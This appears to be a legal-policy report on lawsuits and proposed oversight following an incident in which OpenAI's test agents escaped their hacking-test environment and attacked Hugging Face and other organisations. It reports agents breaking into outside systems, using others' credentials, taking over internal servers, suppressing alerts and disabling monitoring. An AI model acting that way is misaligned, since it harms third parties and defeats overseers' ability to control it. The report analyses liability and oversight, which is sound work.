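State officials had concluded that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, so Attorney General Rob Bonta used older, broader laws to sue OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. A nonprofit had sued over the same attack on 29 September. Neither suit claims negligence, but both rely on facts that would matter in a negligence case. As of 6 December, no court appears to have ruled on the merits of either suit.

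### What California alleges

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it kept such tests under strict control, even though it had removed from the tested models the safeguards it builds into its public ones. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. He blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety.

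According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports the state's claim that only 27 of these incidents were public when it sued. Bonta told reporters that the incidents involved "loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites" (CNBC, quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control*, 2026). That description could cover anything from opening a forbidden web page to breaking into a company's systems, so readers can learn little about the danger from the total without details of each incident.

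*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and RubyGems, which distributes software packages. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. California says some of those agents reached records containing employees' names, dates of birth and addresses.

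California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri disputed the suggestion that the company was uncooperative, saying it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A company can legitimately object that a subpoena asks for too much, and a judge can settle the dispute. The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get the records, through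 the court.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance, give up profits from the risky conduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of eighty incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000. But California courts can count misleading statements by how many people they were likely to reach. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based on many thousands of separate communications.

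### Why the state did not claim negligence

Negligence law mainly compensates people who have suffered harm, and Hugging Face suffered more harm in July than the state did. This would make it harder for the state to claim negligence, but the two claims Bonta chose avoid that problem.

| | Public nuisance | Unfair competition | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Public officials; private claimants only if they suffered a special kind of harm | The attorney general and some other public lawyers; private claimants who lost money or property | Whoever suffered the harm |
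| What they must prove | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | Duty, breach, causation and damage |
| Whether harm must already have happened | No, if it is likely enough | Not when the state sues | Yes |
| Main remedy | An order to remove the danger | An order to stop, the return of money and, for the state, penalties | Compensation |

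These claims suit a state that wants to prevent another attack without spending the trial arguing about how much Hugging Face's repairs cost. They also let Bonta rely on incidents in which nobody lost anything.

A state can claim negligence. Florida did so in June, before the attack, in a suit over ChatGPT that also claims strict liability, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports. The privacy group EPIC says Florida wants the court to find that OpenAI breached a duty of care to the state's consumers. That theory is easier to apply to people who use a company's product than to another business that the company's agents attacked.

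The claim that OpenAI misled the public is probably California's strongest. The state does not have to prove that anyone relied on OpenAI's statements, only that they were likely to deceive. If OpenAI promised constant oversight of its tests, the state can compare that promise with OpenAI's admission that it had not run its chain-of-thought monitors on ExploitGym. The exact wording will matter a lot, because a general promise to take safety seriously is hard to prove false. As at Davis-Besse, a case about statements may also barely cover the most dangerous decisions.

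The nuisance claim is more ambitious. Nuisance law traditionally dealt with things like blocked roads and polluted rivers, and courts disagree about how far to extend it. California's courts applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for homes. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to opioid marketing and overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. OpenAI can argue that its agents invaded the private property of particular companies, not a right belonging to everyone. Bonta answers that anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer is at risk. His argument gets stronger the more outside systems the 80 incidents involved.

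A victory for California would therefore not establish that OpenAI was negligent. But to show that the risk was unreasonable, the state would have to present much of the same evidence about warnings and available precautions that a negligence claimant needs.

### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, filed the September suit. It relies on California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes one to be accessed. The "causes" wording helps LASST because no OpenAI employee personally broke into Hugging Face, but LASST still has to prove knowledge. It alleges that employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

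LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It does not seek damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The suit's weakest point may be LASST's right to bring it. LASST sued under the Unfair Competition Law, so it must show that it has itself lost money or property. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The court required the spending to be separate from the costs of litigation, and OpenAI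 may argue that a group founded to bring lawsuits cannot easily separate the two.

LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was not taking action. Whitmer thought there were "structural reasons" for this. One may be that Nvidia, which bought Hugging Face for roughly $13 billion in September, sells chips to AI developers, including OpenAI. Hugging Face could still sue later, and it would be much better placed than LASST to prove what the attack cost.

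### The letter about preserving evidence

Any of these cases could fail if the evidence disappears. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, listing 11 categories of material that the company should preserve. Several concern people's decisions as well as the agents' actions. The categories include earlier intrusions, notes agents left for one another, safety procedures for tests, and any complaint or recommendation about additional safeguards. The letter also told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers and to stop advanced hacking tests until it could show they were safe.

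The attorneys general warned of sanctions for spoliation, which means destroying or altering evidence that a party should have kept. A judge who finds spoliation can fine the party responsible or let jurors infer that the missing evidence was unfavourable to it. The attorneys general's letter makes it very hard for OpenAI to claim later that it did not expect litigation, although the letter is not a court order.

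The letter's warning came too late to save the messages that OpenAI erased when it rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, before it had much reason to expect a lawsuit. But the letter does cover the encrypted research model. If OpenAI deleted the model now, no court-appointed expert could repeat the runs.

The letter is weaker as evidence of what happened because the attorneys general relied on public reporting, which came partly from unnamed people familiar with OpenAI. They cite reports that earlier tests had involved disconnected monitoring systems and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. A court would need documents or witnesses to establish either point.

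### A duty to strangers

Suppose that Hugging Face did sue OpenAI for negligence. It would first have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care.

California's default rule favours Hugging Face. Under the state's Civil Code, people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or themselves, even if they had no previous dealings with the claimant. Courts make exceptions for policy reasons, considering factors such as how foreseeable the harm was, how blameworthy the conduct was and how much of a burden a duty of care would impose.

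A court could limit OpenAI's duty to organisations whose systems its agents enter or damage. This could answer an objection OpenAI might raise, that it would owe a duty to practically everyone because its agents could reach almost any computer on the internet. Drivers owe a duty to everyone they might hit, and it is manageable because only people they injure can sue. The case for a duty is also stronger because OpenAI created the danger by launching the agents, whereas the law is more hesitant to hold people responsible for merely failing to protect a stranger from someone else.

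### What earlier incidents prove about foreseeability

A claimant has to show only that OpenAI could have predicted that agents might escape from a test and break into someone else's computers, not the exact route from Artifactory to Hugging Face.

Earlier incidents are some of the best evidence of this, but their value depends on how similar they were and when OpenAI learned of them. An incident that staff noticed before the restart on 7 July could give the company actual notice of the danger. An incident that happened before the restart but was discovered afterwards proves less, because the claimant would have to show that a careful company would have been watching closely enough to find it.

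| Incident | What is known about OpenAI's knowledge | Value in proving foreseeability |
|---|---|---|
| An agent uses someone else's Hugging Face login, 13 May | Unclear when staff learned of it | Very similar to part of the July attack, so the date matters a great deal |
| Agents reach the internet and use a message board, May | A team noticed at around the time | Strong evidence that escape was possible |
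| Agents attack RubyGems, May | Became public after July | Strong if staff knew; otherwise evidence of what monitoring might have found |
| Agents use an abandoned German website for weeks | Researchers suggest that OpenAI knew by June | Strong if confirmed, because agents were already misusing an outsider's system |
| Agents take over Artifactory, 26 June | Alert on 27 June; responders found the takeover after the outage on 4 July | Strong, because OpenAI restarted the tests days later |
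| Anthropic's models break into outside organisations, January and April | Anthropic first disclosed incidents on 30 July | None as notice to OpenAI |

The more than 80 incidents need to be sorted in the same way. If 60 of them happened before July and managers had read reports of them, they would badly damage any argument that the attack was a surprise. If staff found nearly all of them afterwards by searching old records, they would be better evidence about OpenAI's monitoring than about what it knew. This is one reason the dispute over the subpoena matters.

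Incidents after the attack cannot show that OpenAI should have foreseen it, but they help Bonta and LASST, who have to persuade a court that the danger continues. Boone writes that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI can cite the safeguards it added after July to argue that no court order is needed.

### Breach and the Hand formula

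To establish a breach, Hugging Face would have to identify something that a reasonable developer would have done and OpenAI did not. A careful company does not take every possible precaution, since some cost far more than they are worth. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. A party is careless if it omits a precaution when

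B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the better comparison is between the precaution's cost and the expected loss it would prevent.

Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on separate networks for its hacking tests. An escape would cause a loss of $100 million.

| Chance of the loss without the precaution | Chance with it | Expected loss prevented | Cost | Result |
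|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | (0.05 − 0.01) × $100 million = $4 million | $2 million | Leaving it out is negligent |
| 2% | 1% | (0.02 − 0.01) × $100 million = $1 million | $2 million | Leaving it out is not negligent |

In the second case, the expected loss without the networks is 2 per cent of $100 million, or $2 million, which is also what the networks cost. But they would only halve the risk, so the developer would be spending $2 million to prevent an expected loss of $1 million. If an escape would instead cost $250 million, the same reduction of one percentage point would be worth $2.5 million, and the developer should pay for the networks.

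The loss in the formula includes everyone's losses, not just the developer's. This matters because a developer that lets its agents run freely on other companies' computers may bear very little of the loss itself. LASST similarly argues that it is unfair for OpenAI to leave other people to deal with the harm from its decisions.

The same formula can be applied to the restart on 7 July, again with invented figures. If another week's pause would have cost OpenAI $5 million, and an attack on an outside company would have caused $50 million in losses, a careful developer would have waited provided the pause reduced the chance of an attack by more than 10 percentage points. The escapes in May and June made another escape quite likely. OpenAI could reply that an escape is not the same as an attack on another company, and that a pause only helps if staff use it to find the problem.

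OpenAI would find it harder to defend omitting cheaper precautions. It could have given the test agents the same standing instructions as its commercial agents at almost no cost. A court would have to judge that omission by what OpenAI knew at the time, and the company measured the benefit of commercial safeguards only after the attack. But OpenAI presumably expected the instructions to help when it gave them to its commercial agents.

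Judges and juries rarely do this arithmetic. A California jury has to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the formula mainly helps organise the argument. It gives frontier developers little help where they would most like guidance, because nobody had a reliable estimate of how often a new model would escape. Jurors who know that the attack happened are also likely to overestimate how probable it looked beforehand.

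### The argument that every lab has the problem

OpenAI has publicly replied to California that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is partly true, given the incidents involving Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by nonprofits in November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants, as well as OpenAI. It cites, among other things, a false report to the Philadelphia police, which it attributes to an Anthropic model.

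A complaint that OpenAI is being treated unfairly will not help it much in court. A defendant usually cannot escape liability by showing that the state has not yet sued its competitors. The more serious version of the argument is that OpenAI took the same care as other developers and therefore met the industry standard.

Judge Hand rejected that defence in a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugboats, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a storm sank a barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so both missed the weather warnings. Other tugs had received the warnings and taken shelter. The owners argued that tugs in general did not yet carry radios, but Hand held that courts decide what care the law requires, even if nobody in the business is taking it. He accepted that common practice is often reasonable, but wrote that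 a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

The radios were cheap and already on sale, so the case applies to some of OpenAI's omissions better than others. OpenAI was already using chain-of-thought monitors elsewhere, so it could hardly argue that they were unavailable for ExploitGym. The case applies less well to a defect in the models' learned behavior, because no developer knew how to train a model that would reliably refuse to cheat. Even then, a claimant could argue that a company that cannot make its agents trustworthy should not put hundreds of them on a network with a known way out.

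OpenAI would also have to prove what the industry's practice was. Developers disclosed most of the other incidents after July, and those disclosures mainly reveal failures. They do not establish that other developers restarted tests days after agents had taken over a server. A court might instead take the relevant custom from security researchers, who have long kept the computer viruses they study on isolated machines.

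The argument could even help the plaintiffs. If every major lab had recognised by July that its agents might escape, OpenAI would struggle to call the attack unforeseeable. OpenAI would be safer claiming that the whole industry discovered the problem only after the attack, but the warnings in May and June make that difficult too.

Courts let some professions set their own standards. In most American malpractice cases, a doctor who follows accepted medical practice is not negligent. Medicine has licensing, required training and a large body of research behind its customs. AI developers have none of these in a comparable form, so a court has little reason to defer to their customs.

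### Causation through an agent's own choices

Hugging Face would next have to prove that OpenAI's carelessness caused the attack. Part of this is the factual question of whether the attack would have happened anyway. A longer pause would have prevented it, at least for a while. Better monitoring might not have, because on-call staff had let the run continue after a real alert in June. To defeat the claim on this point, OpenAI might have to argue that its staff would have ignored another alert, which would be an awkward defence because it points to a separate breach.

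The other part is whether the agents' choices broke the chain of causation between OpenAI's conduct and the harm. If someone carelessly leaves a van unlocked and a thief runs over a pedestrian with it, a court may decide that the thief's crime broke that chain. OpenAI's agents also made something like choices, and a few refused to take part.

However, an AI agent, unlike a thief, is not a legal person. California has also removed the simplest version of the defence. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Even without that rule, a harmful act does not normally break the chain of causation when the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a defendant fails to isolate a hacking agent and it hacks someone.

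Under section 1714.46, OpenAI can still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that others were partly to blame. Its agents found working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's servers. If a jury decided that Hugging Face was 20 per cent responsible, California's comparative fault rule would reduce Hugging Face's compensation by 20 per cent.

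### Financial loss without injury

Damage could be the hardest element to prove. Nobody was hurt, and the agents are not known to have destroyed any equipment. Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly staff time, replaced credentials, rebuilt servers and the exposure of private code.

American courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss, because one careless act can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. The California Supreme Court applied this principle in 2019 to a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Thousands of residents had moved out and local businesses had lost customers, but the court held that businesses could not recover lost income if they had suffered no injury or property damage.

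Hugging Face has a better case than those businesses because the agents entered its servers and ran commands on them. It could argue that a server it can no longer trust is damaged property, even if the hardware is intact. OpenAI could reply that the machines still worked and that copying code leaves the original in place. Courts have not settled how far altered or stolen data counts as property damage. A company that only used Hugging Face and lost a day's work checking its accounts would have a much weaker claim.

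### Why the hacking statute fits badly

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 lets victims of hacking sue over financial loss. They can recover the cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring their systems if it reaches $5,000 in a year. California's computer crime law also covers the cost of checking whether an intruder changed anything. But both laws depend on what the defendant knew or intended. The main federal offence is accessing a computer "intentionally" and without authorisation.

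Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, explains that hacking law assumes a person intended to break in. In July, the agents chose the target, and some recognised that they had no permission, but agents cannot commit a crime. OpenAI's employees can, but nothing published so far suggests that any of them wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face or knew about the attack while it was happening.

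A ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, supports the same conclusion. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports the court's view that a person, not an AI tool, does the "accessing" under the federal law. It can be difficult to decide which person that is. If a user tells an agent to log in to a particular website, the user is an obvious candidate. The answer is less obvious for OpenAI's staff, who had told the agents to attack only ExploitGym's targets.

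Prosecutors could try to prove wilful blindness, the doctrine that helped convict David Geisen over the Davis-Besse letters. They would need to show that someone at OpenAI believed it very likely that agents were breaking into outside systems and deliberately avoided finding out. It would not be enough to show carelessness, which the decision to let the June test continue may suggest. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that nobody had filed criminal charges over the attack by mid-October.

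Hugging Face could therefore be unable to recover its losses under either kind of law. Negligence law covers careless testing but may not compensate this type of loss. The hacking statutes do compensate it, but they require more than carelessness, and the federal act bars civil suits under it for the negligent design of software.

### The European Union's product liability directive

European law will soon offer some claimants an easier route. The EU revised its product liability directive in 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new version into national law. The new version treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and causation, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

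The directive also makes these things easier to prove when the manufacturer holds the evidence:

- **Disclosure.** Once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- **Presumption of a defect.** The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
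- **Presumption of causation.** If the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that one caused the other.
- **Help with complexity.** If proving a defect or causation would still be excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that it is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Suppose that in 2027 someone in Lyon buys an AI agent to organise files on a home computer, and it deletes ten years of family photographs. The owner cannot examine the model, but can show the court the instructions and the empty folders. The court could order the developer to produce the agent's transcript. If the developer had kept the transcript and refused to produce it, the court would have to presume a defect. In California, the owner could also demand the transcript after filing a lawsuit, but a refusal would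 not automatically create an equivalent presumption, and a judge would decide what sanction to impose.

Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under the directive, even if the attack had happened a year later, because only individuals can. The directive also excludes property and data used exclusively for professional purposes. It compensates for destroyed or corrupted data, but not for copied source code. It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

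Developers also have a defence that resembles foreseeability but is harder to meet. A manufacturer can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Showing that a reasonable company would have missed the defect is not enough. An AI developer's defence would probably fail if anyone, including its own researchers, had already published evidence of the flaw.

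Businesses in Europe harmed by someone else's AI agent still have to rely on each country's ordinary law of fault, which leaves them in a position closer to that of businesses in the United States. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in such cases.

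## The Cyber Safety Review Board and the proposals in Congress

The lawsuits may eventually establish whether OpenAI broke the law. But when its agents attacked Hugging Face, the United States had no standing body responsible for explaining such an attack to the public. The closest precedent was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which reviewed major cyber incidents from 2022 until the government dismissed its members in January 2025. Several bills in Congress would create a successor to the board, and others would regulate AI developers directly.

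### A board that relied on cooperation

President Joe Biden ordered the Board's creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it the following February. According to DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), its purpose was to investigate complex cybersecurity failures and turn the lessons into recommendations. This resembles the NTSB's purpose, but the Board had no power to subpoena documents or witnesses, so companies could refuse to take part.

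The Board could have up to 20 members. Some were senior officials from agencies such as the Justice Department and the National Security Agency, and the rest were executives and researchers from the private sector. They served part-time, with support from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security.

A review could begin when the government formed a special group to coordinate its response to a significant cyber incident, or when the president or the secretary of homeland security asked for one. This gave officials a lot of discretion. A fixed threshold would have given them less, but one of $20 million would have meant roughly 50 investigations in five years, far more than the Board's part-time members could manage. The Board published three reviews, and the first two dealt with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and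 with Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers.

### The stolen Microsoft key

The third review concerned Microsoft's email service. When someone logs in to an online mailbox, the provider issues a token, a piece of data that proves who they are, and signs it with a secret key. The provider's servers accept any token with a valid signature, so anyone who steals the key can make tokens for other people's mailboxes without knowing their passwords.

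In May 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government began using one of Microsoft's keys to enter mailboxes belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department discovered the intrusion in June through an alert it had written to detect unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on detailed logs that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a more expensive service. Victims without those logs had little chance of noticing the intrusion.

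The Board spent seven months on the case and gathered information from 20 organisations and experts. Microsoft cooperated fully. The report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, appeared in April 2024 and identified several avoidable errors:

- **The key should have been out of use.** Microsoft created it in 2016 and had meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand, and the company stopped replacing them after the process contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had no alert to warn staff that an old key was still active.
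- **The key worked on the wrong accounts.** It was supposed to be valid only for personal accounts, but a software flaw made Microsoft's servers accept it for business and government accounts too.
- **Microsoft did not detect the theft.** It learned of the intrusion from a customer.

### A missing cause and a finding about culture

Nobody established how the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation, in which an automatic record of a 2021 system crash had accidentally included the key and the hackers had found the record through an engineer's compromised account. In November 2023 Microsoft told the Board that it had no evidence the record ever contained the key, but it didn't correct its public account until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. The company had considered 46 hypotheses, including that the hackers had used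 a quantum computer to break the encryption, but it no longer had logs that could settle the question.

The Board still concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It could reach these conclusions because several of the company's failings mattered however the hackers had stolen the key. If Microsoft had retired the key on time, for example, they could not have used it in 2023. The Board also found that Google, Amazon and Oracle had security controls that Microsoft lacked, which made it hard to argue that better practice was unrealistic.

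An AI investigation could proceed in the same way. Investigators may never learn how much each training reward contributed to the agents' behaviour at OpenAI, but they could still judge the decision to restart the tests after agents had escaped. But not knowing the full cause limits what investigators can recommend. Microsoft could replace the key and improve its storage, but it could not be certain it had closed the route the hackers took.

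The Board treated the uncorrected blog post as further evidence of a poor culture. For six months, customers trying to assess their own risk had relied on an explanation that Microsoft had not proved. Early root-cause reports from AI developers can also be unreliable. Anthropic took about six weeks to withdraw its first explanation of what its models had believed.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft had begun a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the Board was still working. It expanded the programme a month after the Board's report. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security when it conflicted with other priorities, and the company tied part of senior executives' pay to progress on security. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every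 problem the Board had identified.

By September 2024 Microsoft reported that it was storing its signing keys in specialised hardware and replacing them automatically, which fixed the most obvious technical failure. It also said it would keep security logs for at least two years. Microsoft had agreed to give more customers detailed logs at no extra charge in July 2023, under pressure from CISA and before the Board began its review, so the review did not prompt that wider access to logs.

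These changes show that an inquiry without legal powers can influence even a very large company. But Microsoft had good reasons to respond. The US government is one of its biggest customers, and officials' emails had been stolen. An AI developer with fewer government contracts might find it easier to ignore such findings.

It is harder to tell whether Microsoft became more secure overall. In July 2025 hackers, including groups linked to China, broke into organisations through flaws in its SharePoint software after Microsoft's first fix proved incomplete. The attack suggests that changing a security culture takes longer than replacing keys, though it involved a different product and doesn't prove that the reforms failed.

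### Conflicts of interest and the end of the Board

The Board's private-sector members brought expertise that the government would have struggled to hire, but many worked for companies with an interest in the findings. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was an executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft, and she recused herself from the Microsoft review. Her replacement for that review, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that also competes with Microsoft, but had left it in 2020. Recusal could keep a direct competitor out of a review, but critics worried that people who depended on the same industry for work would still be judging one another.

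The government members also had conflicts of interest, because their agencies might share the blame for an incident. Biden's order had required the Board to begin with the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian hackers used a software update to enter federal agencies. Officials assigned it the Log4j vulnerability instead, explaining that others had already studied SolarWinds. The Board never reviewed the attack, so whatever the officials' motive, the government avoided a public review of its own defences.

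There was less disagreement about whether the country needed such a board. At a U.S. Senate hearing in January 2024, the security executive Tarah Wheeler called for it to be "a critical line in our defenses" against Chinese and Russian attacks. Trey Herr, a cybersecurity scholar at the Atlantic Council, argued that the Board had not reached its final form. Herr (2024) compared it with the first body to investigate civil aviation accidents, created in the 1920s. Congress did not make the NTSB fully independent until 1974, so an investigative body's early weaknesses need not be permanent.

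The Department of Homeland Security had already proposed a stronger version. *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have established the Board by law, and the department also wanted the Board to have limited subpoena power. After a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled computers around the world in July 2024, Representative Ritchie Torres planned another bill to write the Board into law. According to MeriTalk, he wanted an automatic federal investigation after a serious cyber event, "be it an attack or an accident".

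Congress had passed neither proposal when Donald Trump returned to office. On 20 January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including the Board's members, saying it wanted to eliminate the misuse of resources. The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that had penetrated American telephone companies. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that the dismissals would delay the investigation. The Board does not appear to have published a report on the campaign.

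A statute with fixed terms and a legal duty to investigate would have made it harder to stop the Board's investigation with a single memo. It could not have guaranteed that the Board finished, because a president can also leave seats on a statutory board empty.

### The federal reporting rule

A separate law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. They must also report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. These requirements begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

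CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. Industry groups objected that it was too broad and overlapped with other reporting requirements. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and set a new target of May 2026, more than four years after Biden signed the law.

The Act has two useful features that the state AI laws lack. First, CISA can request information from a company it believes has failed to report, and then issue a subpoena. Second, the company's report and any documents created solely to prepare it can't be used as evidence in lawsuits, which lets the company report candidly. Litigants can still obtain the company's other records, so the underlying facts aren't hidden.

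But the Act was designed for the victims of attacks. Hugging Face might have had to report that someone had broken into its servers, if it met CISA's definition of a covered company. OpenAI would have had no duty under the Act to report that its agents were responsible. It might have had to report the agents' takeover of its own research systems on 19 July, depending on the final definitions. The Act also excludes near misses.

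### Proposals for a new board

On 24 September 2026, Democratic Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Markey argued that the public was learning about the AI attacks "piecemeal" because companies with little incentive to disclose their failures controlled the investigations. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a body that would differ from the earlier Board in nearly every important respect.

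| | Cyber Safety Review Board | Board proposed by Markey |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Act of Congress |
| Members | Up to 20 officials and private-sector experts chosen by Homeland Security | Five, whom the president would nominate and the Senate would have to approve; each would serve five years, and one party could hold at most three seats |
| Subject | Significant cyber incidents selected by the government | Attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight |
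| Evidence | Voluntary cooperation | Power to subpoena witnesses |
| Staff | Support from CISA | Engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts |
| Fault | No power to punish, but free to criticise a company | No decisions on legal fault or liability |

The subpoena power would matter most because it would let the board question the staff who let the June test continue and the people who approved the restart. Wijk and colleagues could investigate only what OpenAI had agreed to. The board's technical staff could also test a developer's explanation, so the board would not have to rely on people with other full-time jobs.

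The bill's limits could still exclude the incident that inspired it. The US government counts information technology as critical infrastructure, but a platform for sharing AI models may not count as critical. An attack abroad would be even harder to cover. In June, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian prime minister said the company first notified his government on 10 September, in an email to a general inbox. The attack affected no American federal system. A trigger based on unauthorised access by a frontier developer's agents would cover both cases more clearly.

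Markey's board would also have to coordinate with the secretary of commerce. This could prevent two agencies from demanding the same records. But several other bills would make the Commerce Department the main regulator of frontier AI, so the board might have to criticise the department it was working with. Congress removed the NTSB from the Department of Transportation to avoid this problem.

A bipartisan proposal followed in November. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) places it amid a series of technology outages and alongside proposals for safeguards on the government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies. Support from both parties would give a new board a better chance of surviving a change of government than the first one had. It also makes sense for one board to cover both cyber and AI incidents. The Hugging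 Face attack was both a hack and an accident in an AI test, so a board with expertise in only one field would have missed part of the explanation.

Any new board will need a rule on whether its findings can be used in court. American courts can admit the findings of official investigations in civil cases, so a jury might see a board's report even if the board were told not to assign fault. If claimants could use the report, developers' lawyers would treat every interview as part of a lawsuit. But if Congress protected everything the board collected, claimants might lose evidence they could otherwise have obtained. The NTSB's arrangement is a reasonable compromise because litigants can use the facts from an investigation but not the Board's conclusions.

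Senator Mark Warner, also a Democrat, has taken a more modest approach. His bill would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) within 90 days of becoming law (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). It defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This definition could stay useful for longer than a threshold based on computing power, but someone has to test a model to know whether it qualifies. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists Warner's bill to improve the tracking of AI incidents as introduced on 21 July, with no co-sponsors.

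### Bills that would regulate developers

Most of the other federal proposals would impose duties on developers before or during an incident. None appears to have passed either chamber by 6 December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department | Introduced in the House on 25 June |
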